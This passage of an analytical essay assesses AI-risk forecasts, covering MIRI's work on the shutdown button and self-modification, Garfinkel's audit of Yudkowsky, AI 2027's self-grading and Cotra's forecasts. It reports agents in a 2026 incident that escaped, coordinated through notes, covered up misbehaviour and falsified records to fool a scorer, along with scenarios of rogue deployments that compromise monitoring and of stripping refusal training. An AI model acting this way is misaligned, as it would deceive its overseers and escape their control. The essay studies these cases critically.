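The early model also influenced which problems safety researchers chose. If a seed AI is going to rewrite itself many times, its makers need to be sure that each new version keeps the goals of the last. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that replaces itself only after proving that its replacement is safe. The natural argument has three steps:

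1. The replacement acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the replacement proves is true.
3. So its actions are safe.

The second step is a problem because of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It implies that a consistent proof system cannot show in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent can therefore trust a replacement that uses a weaker proof system than its own, but not one that uses the same system. If every version has to be weaker than the last, the process can't go on for long. Researchers at MIRI found partial ways around this obstacle, but companies have had no use for them because they train and test new neural networks rather than prove theorems about their behaviour.

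MIRI's work on the off switch has had more influence. In 2015 Soares and colleagues asked how to give a utility maximizer a shutdown button. Suppose the machine scores 10 if it finishes its work and 5 if somebody presses the button. It will try to stop people from pressing it. If a shutdown scores 15, the machine will press the button itself. If both outcomes score 10, the machine has no reason to prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. They concluded that the problem was still wide open.

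Palisade Research's shutdown tests in 2025 addressed much the same question. But a language model has no explicit score for the button that an engineer could adjust, and a clearer instruction was what worked at Google DeepMind. So the work on the button identified something useful to test, but the fix did not come from its mathematics.

| Work | What it assumes about the AI | Use on neural networks by 2026 |
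|---|---|---|
| Proofs about self-rewriting agents | It reasons by formal proof and rewrites its own program | None in ordinary training |
| Mathematics of the shutdown button | It maximizes a score that engineers can set | Researchers test for the same problem |
| Human feedback | It can learn from rewards | A standard part of training |
| Interpretability | It is a neural network that people can look inside | Researchers use it to look for hidden aims |
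| Control, which Redwood Research helped to develop | It may be trying to cause harm | Researchers use it to design tests and safeguards |

The useful methods still have limits. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could look inside the model and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Interpretability tools helped, but a sceptic compared the exercise to killing cancer cells in a dish, because the researchers had planted the objective themselves. Finding an objective that nobody planted may be much harder.

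People who worried about AI studied both neural networks and idealised agents, so the worry itself did not send them in the wrong direction. The difference came from what they thought AI would be like. Olah studied neural networks because they already existed, which gave him answers he could check. MIRI studied an idealised agent because its staff expected a new kind of program that people would have to understand before running it.

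MIRI had some reason to choose theoretical work when it began, since nobody knew in the 2000s which approach to AI would succeed. Theory can also take decades to become useful, and some researchers think this work would succeed given a hundred years. The proofs might still become important if a system fully redesigned itself. But neural networks were improving quickly after 2012, and an institute that wanted to prepare for several futures could have moved more of its effort to them. MIRI's mistake, unlike Wegener's mistake about forces, therefore took effort away from other useful research.

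### Credit for a forecast that the forecaster helped along

A forecaster who helps to bring about the predicted event has an unfair advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2015 most experts gave a 10% chance that companies would be selling highly capable chatbots within ten years, and somebody in the AI safety community gave 50%. When it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in that person's favour. If the experts had known about the community's coming work on larger models and human feedback, they might have said 20%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Part of the forecaster's advantage came from knowing the community's plans, not from understanding AI better than the experts.

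The discount is larger for some people than for others. Good died in 2009, before any of these companies existed, so his forecast loses no credit. Yudkowsky's documented contribution to DeepMind is an introduction, so his forecasts should lose little. Amodei expected large models to work and then built one, so his success shows engineering skill as well as foresight. But his belief could not have made a bad method work, so the colleagues who doubted the large model were wrong about something he did not control.

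People who warned about AI had the most influence over when it arrived and which companies led, and much less over whether it would ever become important. They may also have helped make one of their own predictions come true, that AI would be hard to control, because they added to the race between companies, and companies that race have less time to test their systems.

A warning can also look foolish because people listened and took precautions that prevented the disaster. A forecaster can reduce this problem by saying what will happen if people do nothing, or if several companies compete, so that others can later check whether those conditions held before judging the forecast.

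Matthews's trust in the community should be treated with the same care. He counts its members' influence on the AI industry as a sign that they were right to take the technology seriously. Anyone who accepts that also has to count the AI race, which some of the same people helped start.

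## Whether the record earns trust in present forecasts

The AI safety community that Matthews decided to trust disagrees about the size of the danger. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone, while others who took the risk seriously put the chance at a few percent. Newcomers who can't check the arguments have to decide whose estimate to believe, and many gave Yudkowsky's a lot of weight because he had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else.

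### Garfinkel's audit

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that, given Yudkowsky's record, his probabilities deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on AI risk. He gave six examples from that record.

1. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless a superintelligence came first.
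2. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute was also working on a programming language for the job, called Flare, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.
3. In the 2008 debate with Hanson he expected a few insights and very little computing power to set off an enormous jump in economic output.
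4. In the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, although his arguments had important gaps.
5. In 2016 he introduced AI risk with the coherence argument, which Shah and others later criticised.
6. He has never publicly taken account of this record. He disavowed his work from before 2003, but mainly because it had neglected alignment.

Garfinkel counts only the first two as fairly clear failures. The third needs qualifying because Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's figure of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, except perhaps at the very end. He expected an AI to take "some number of years" to reach a critical point, then to gain two to six orders of magnitude (still a hundredfold to a millionfold) before it had nanotechnology, and more after that.

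What AI does later doesn't affect whether early thinkers were more confident than their arguments justified. Garfinkel points out that early presentations often based the danger on a sudden takeoff, so a high probability of doom needed a strong case for suddenness. He found four main reasons in the 2008 debate for expecting a sudden takeoff: a person's genes fit into less than a gigabyte, the brain doesn't look very complicated beside an operating system, a small change in design separates people from chimpanzees, and natural selection produced the human mind by a simple process. Garfinkel finds it plausible that a short program could produce a mind. But a short program can still need a huge amount of computing power, so the size of the genome is weak evidence about whether a small team could succeed.

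Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He defends the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He also admits that he hadn't fully read some of the texts, and thinks there is about an even chance that he will have to correct something.

These admissions limit what the audit can show. Six failures would be a poor record out of ten forecasts but an excellent one out of sixty. The list leaves out, for instance, that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and Garfinkel wrote it before the Olympiad result favored Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first forecast. Garfinkel replies that this forecast resembles Yudkowsky's later view of AI, since both express unusually high confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone. The examples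 are good evidence against treating Yudkowsky as exceptionally reliable, but they can't show that he is worse than other forecasters.

### Good questions and good numbers

Ngo, who had also criticised the coherence argument, replied in the comments that a mixed record is the "price of entry" for people who break new ground. Ngo argued that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim, and that people easily forget how hard an argument would have been to invent once somebody has made it. Ngo would discount Yudkowsky's stated confidence but follow the general direction of his views more than almost anybody else's.

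Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky was innovative, but answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the people in this discussion had already agreed to take AI risk seriously, but they still needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Ngo doubted that the exact number affects many decisions, and he illustrated this with a grant. One commenter, whom Ngo calls Rohin, had asked whether somebody should fund an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo assumed that the value of the grant depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and Ngo is 10% sure. Somebody who halves Yudkowsky's confidence and then gives him 30% of the weight gets

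0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

compared with 0.1 on Ngo's view alone. The grant looks about twice as valuable, which rarely turns a bad grant into a good one when so much else is uncertain.

The commenter thought the differences could be thousands of times larger. If there is a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them, so its estimated value is 5,000 times higher. The commenter also guessed that Yudkowsky would value a project on his own health and management skills about 1,000 times as much as all other alignment research, whereas the commenter would value it a tenth or a hundredth as much. These figures were second-hand, and Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

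Ngo's method of partial weighting can be applied to the commenter's numbers, this time without halving anyone's confidence.

| | Pandemic work (share of futures in which it matters) | Project on Yudkowsky's health (value compared with all other alignment work) |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter's view | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| View the commenter attributes to Yudkowsky | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| Average, with 30% weight on Yudkowsky | 0.35 | 300 |
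| Change from the commenter's view | 1.4 times lower | 3,000 times higher |

Giving Yudkowsky's views 30% of the weight does little harm to the causes he would dismiss, because the other 70% still supports them. But his views almost completely determine the decision wherever he claims an enormous benefit, since 30% of a huge number is still huge. Ngo gets his twofold answer by assuming that everyone agrees how valuable the grant would be if Yudkowsky were right.

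Ngo's solution is to divide the money among views instead of averaging their values. A view with 30% of the weight then determines how 30% of the budget is spent, however large its claimed benefits. The commenter found this reasonable but pointed out that cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still move a fifth of the money. Garfinkel's question of how much weight Yudkowsky deserves therefore still matters.

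Ngo also thought people's views should get more weight if they recommend better actions. He imagined a Kurzweil who correctly foresees the importance of computing power but believes nobody can change the future, and so would be no help to a funder. Yudkowsky does better by this standard because he urged people to start technical work on alignment early. But his own institute spent much of that effort on a kind of machine that nobody built, so his advice to start early has a better record than his advice on what to do.

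### Grading a story about 2027

Yudkowsky rarely attached dates to his later views, but some present forecasters do. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, uses its AI to speed up research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. AI kills everyone in one of the two endings.

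In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is only about 11%. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It measured the pace of real events relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. The overall score was about 0.65, and most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

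| Topic | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was among the worst. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group attributed this mostly to the forecasters lowering their estimate of the speed-up AI was already providing in early 2025. So they had been wrong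 about the present as well as the rate of change.

The fictional takeoff starts about 21 months and ends about 33 months after April 2025. Dividing by the score of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly from now on, and allowing for that moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group's medians have moved about as much as this correction. Its *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that in about three months Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. One reason was a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements. Forecasters should change their dates when the data change, but readers should treat such a date as accurate to within a few years at best.

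A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* at LessWrong objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. In *AI 2027*'s account of late 2025, the fictional company's AI sometimes hides evidence that it has failed a task to get better ratings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records to fool a scorer, so that part of the story has held up well.

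*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also forecast human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judges three of the essay's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open models would fade.

### Who did best on 2025

Forecasting contests are better evidence than a group's assessment of its own forecasts, because everyone answers the same questions. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how AI would progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

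| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (a strong human solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
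| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. With only 11 questions and 421 entrants, some of the people near the top must have been lucky. Their other results give more reason to take them seriously, but a high place in this contest alone would not.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

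Forecasters who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later, with no statistically significant difference. Someone can forecast next year's test scores accurately and still be badly wrong about whether high scores lead to a takeoff, so accuracy about 2025 is little help in deciding whose view of the 2030s to trust.

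The boldest forecasts for 2025 did badly. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by then, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and none did.

Cautious experts have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, within nine months, both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. The median expert now expects AI to outdo the best professionals at nearly all mental work around 2050, if it does so this century. In another 2026 publication, the institute says recent test results suggest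 that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If forecasters keep revising in the same direction and can predict which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. That is a reason to move somewhat towards the views of people who expected fast progress, but not to adopt Yudkowsky's probability of doom. The experts underestimated how quickly AI would become more capable, and the surveys didn't test predictions of what AI will do to people.

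### What surprised Cotra

Cotra found that her forecasts for 2025 had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published forecasts for that year, including a METR time horizon of 24 hours and a score of 169 on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra had already reached 167 on that index by September.

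Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five harder ones with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of August, when she thought AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had forecast. AI had finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score on the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also found proofs and counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, although it probably wrote too poorly to turn them into papers for a top journal by itself. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which are disproportionately easy for AI.

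The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of this skill. After helping to investigate it, Cotra listed in Planned Obsolescence five things she had been "very wrong about" when the work began:

- She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had launched several helpers.
- She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be a garbled account of something routine.
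- She had believed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks.
- She had not expected them to risk their own results for one another.
- She had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour.

All five mistakes made the attack seem milder than it was. She was also misjudging an event that had already happened, though the public knew little about it. Trend lines had helped her forecast scores, but they gave no information about what hundreds of agents would do once they could talk to one another.

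Cotra then said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. These agents might then compromise the company's monitoring and recruit each new model, while the company and the government hand them more and more work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she said the attack might be the clearest warning people ever get.

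Some parts of this claim are easier to check than others. By spring 2027 people can ask whether agents could set up a hidden deployment, though a successful one would be hard to see. Nobody can measure whether an event is halfway to a takeover, because the remaining steps may be much harder or much easier than the earlier ones. In January Cotra had put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control during 2026 at 0.5%. Her good score for 2025 is a reason to listen to her on both hidden deployments and takeover, but her competitive record covers only questions like the first, which people can settle within a year.

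### The old conclusion on new premises

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Their conclusion is stronger than Yudkowsky's early one, but they defend it differently.

| Step | Early version | 2025 book |
|---|---|---|
| How people build the AI | Programmers design a seed AI | Companies "grow" large neural networks that nobody understands |
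| Why its goals are wrong | Nobody can write down all human values | Training produces strange desires that only loosely match what it rewards |
| How it gets ahead | It rewrites itself within weeks or hours | It may improve itself, but the exact route hardly matters |
| Why it kills people | It is indifferent and wants their resources | The same |
| Why people can't learn from mistakes | The first very powerful AI is also the last chance | The same |

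The account of goals has improved the most. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating high-calorie food and produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. The cheating models and the Hugging Face attack fit this account reasonably well, since training rewarded passing tests and the agents tried to pass in ways nobody wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares also defend forecasts that get the path wrong. They say they can predict the outcome of superintelligence without knowing the path to it, just as people can confidently predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without predicting where any of its molecules will go. But the physics of melting is extremely well tested and holds whichever paths the molecules take. Nobody has tested a theory of what superintelligent machines do, so the comparison assumes the confidence that the rest of the book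 has to justify.

A conclusion that survives the loss of its premises may be robust because it always had other support, or its defenders may be protecting it by finding new support whenever the old support fails. Changes in confidence help distinguish these cases. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and it falls to 19% if one route turns out to be impossible. Even a robust conclusion therefore becomes less probable when a route is ruled out, and someone whose confidence never falls probably isn't basing it on those routes.

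Yudkowsky's confidence rose from about 50% in the early 2010s to near certainty by 2022, while the seed AI became less plausible. He can give reasons for the change. Companies had chosen methods they didn't understand, a possibility his 2006 chapter had already raised. Progress was also faster than he had expected, and he thought alignment research was failing. But language models understood ordinary morality earlier than he had expected, and the first capable systems arrived while they were still weak enough for people to study and correct. His final estimate hardly seems to reflect this good news, so his conclusion looks partly robust to the loss of the original mechanism and partly protected from contrary evidence.

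Wildeford (2025), who reviewed the book, thought scaling AI to superintelligence would be seriously dangerous even where the warnings are overconfident. He worried more about the AI companies' overconfidence.

Sceptics also keep their conclusions when the reasons for them fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that people used to dismiss the danger because it would require companies to "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then got it by ordinary means. Anyone who had doubted the danger for that reason should have become more worried.

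### Danger without a rogue AI

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science and technology, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the debate over rogue AI has distracted people from a simpler danger, which comes from the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it. He says many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk.

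Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people exist. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the end of the world. According to a historian Nielsen cites, the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed far fewer because they mostly went wrong, and Nielsen fears that AI would give such a group the competence Aum lacked.

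Nielsen argues that people can cheaply remove the training companies use to make their AI refuse dangerous requests. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an open model much more helpful with dangerous viruses. Some armies, open-source groups and idealists would also want a model that withholds nothing. Nielsen therefore doubts that alignment is the right goal, since it makes AI more useful and speeds up progress without stopping somebody else from building an AI that helps with anything.

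This argument depends on a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, and Nielsen says that nobody yet knows of one. It doesn't require a single goal pursued without limit or one project that gets ahead of the rest of the world. The idea of a recipe for ruin comes from Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, so Nielsen's concern isn't wholly independent of the early writers. He also expects superintelligence to give individuals a sudden jump in ability, faster than governments can adapt. As evidence that experts can misjudge such jumps, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, but that example shows only that sudden jumps sometimes happen.

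In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the early model and the expectation of a sudden jump. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because although better methods may appear quickly, people still have to turn them into products and organisations have to change how they work. They think people can keep control of AI by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. They also think nobody would give great power to a paperclip machine that took its orders too literally, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs.

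Like Nielsen, they doubt that aligning individual models can prevent misuse, and they would strengthen society's other defences. They are more hopeful than he is that those defences can keep up. Part of the evidence supports them, because AI's test scores have improved faster than its usefulness for many jobs. But even forecasters who expected rapid progress underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, which suggests that customers are adopting AI more quickly than a view of slow adoption implies.

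The Hugging Face attack partly supports their view, because strict limits on access and better monitoring would probably have prevented it. But it also weakens their view, because OpenAI was testing a prototype that it had no plan to release, so the harm occurred without any of the delays that slow down ordinary products.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a more confident sceptic predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 beyond the hype of 2025. The Hugging Face attack makes that forecast very hard to defend. The sceptic also predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving", which could yet come true, depending on what "meaningfully" means.

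### Premises that present forecasts inherit

Laudan's history of successful but false theories gives a general reason to doubt present ones, but forecasts deserve particular doubt where they repeat a premise the early writers were overconfident about. Current disagreements can help identify those premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people can recover from failures. The sample covers only one podcast, but Bostrom's sudden leap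 was also a claim about speed and recovery.

LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to protect them from hostile AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that this hope failed when the Hugging Face attack tested it. One poorly monitored test can't settle the question, but it shows that defensive AI won't be in place automatically.

The next table sets out which present claims depend on the old premises.

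| Present claim | Premise in common with the early model | Evidence on the premise so far |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence follows automated programming within a year or so (*AI 2027*) | Self-improvement is strong enough to feed on itself | AI speeds up some research, but no explosion has followed |
| One company leads by many months (*AI 2027*) | A single project pulls away | The lead in 2025 was two months at most |
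| Extinction is almost certain (Yudkowsky and Soares) | People get only one chance | Nobody has tested it, though people have learned from weaker systems |
| Agents could take over an AI company and then more (Cotra) | AI hides its aims until it is strong | Agents worked together against a scorer but wrote down their plans |
| Superintelligence lets small groups kill billions (Nielsen) | Ability jumps too fast for people to adapt | Progress is fast, but no model has leapt far above the trend |
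| Human-level AI arrives around 2030 (forecasts from computing power) | None of these | Earlier dates were wrong mainly about algorithms and the brain |

*AI 2027* improves on the early model in one important respect, because its fictional company needs enormous amounts of computing power. But it still gives one company a long lead, a prediction that had failed by early 2026. Its authors have corrected their dates in public, which makes their work more trustworthy than an unfalsifiable forecast. However, their grades cover 2025, and in their story AI doesn't take over programming until 2027. Even if every grade is right, the grades provide no new evidence that the takeoff will follow.
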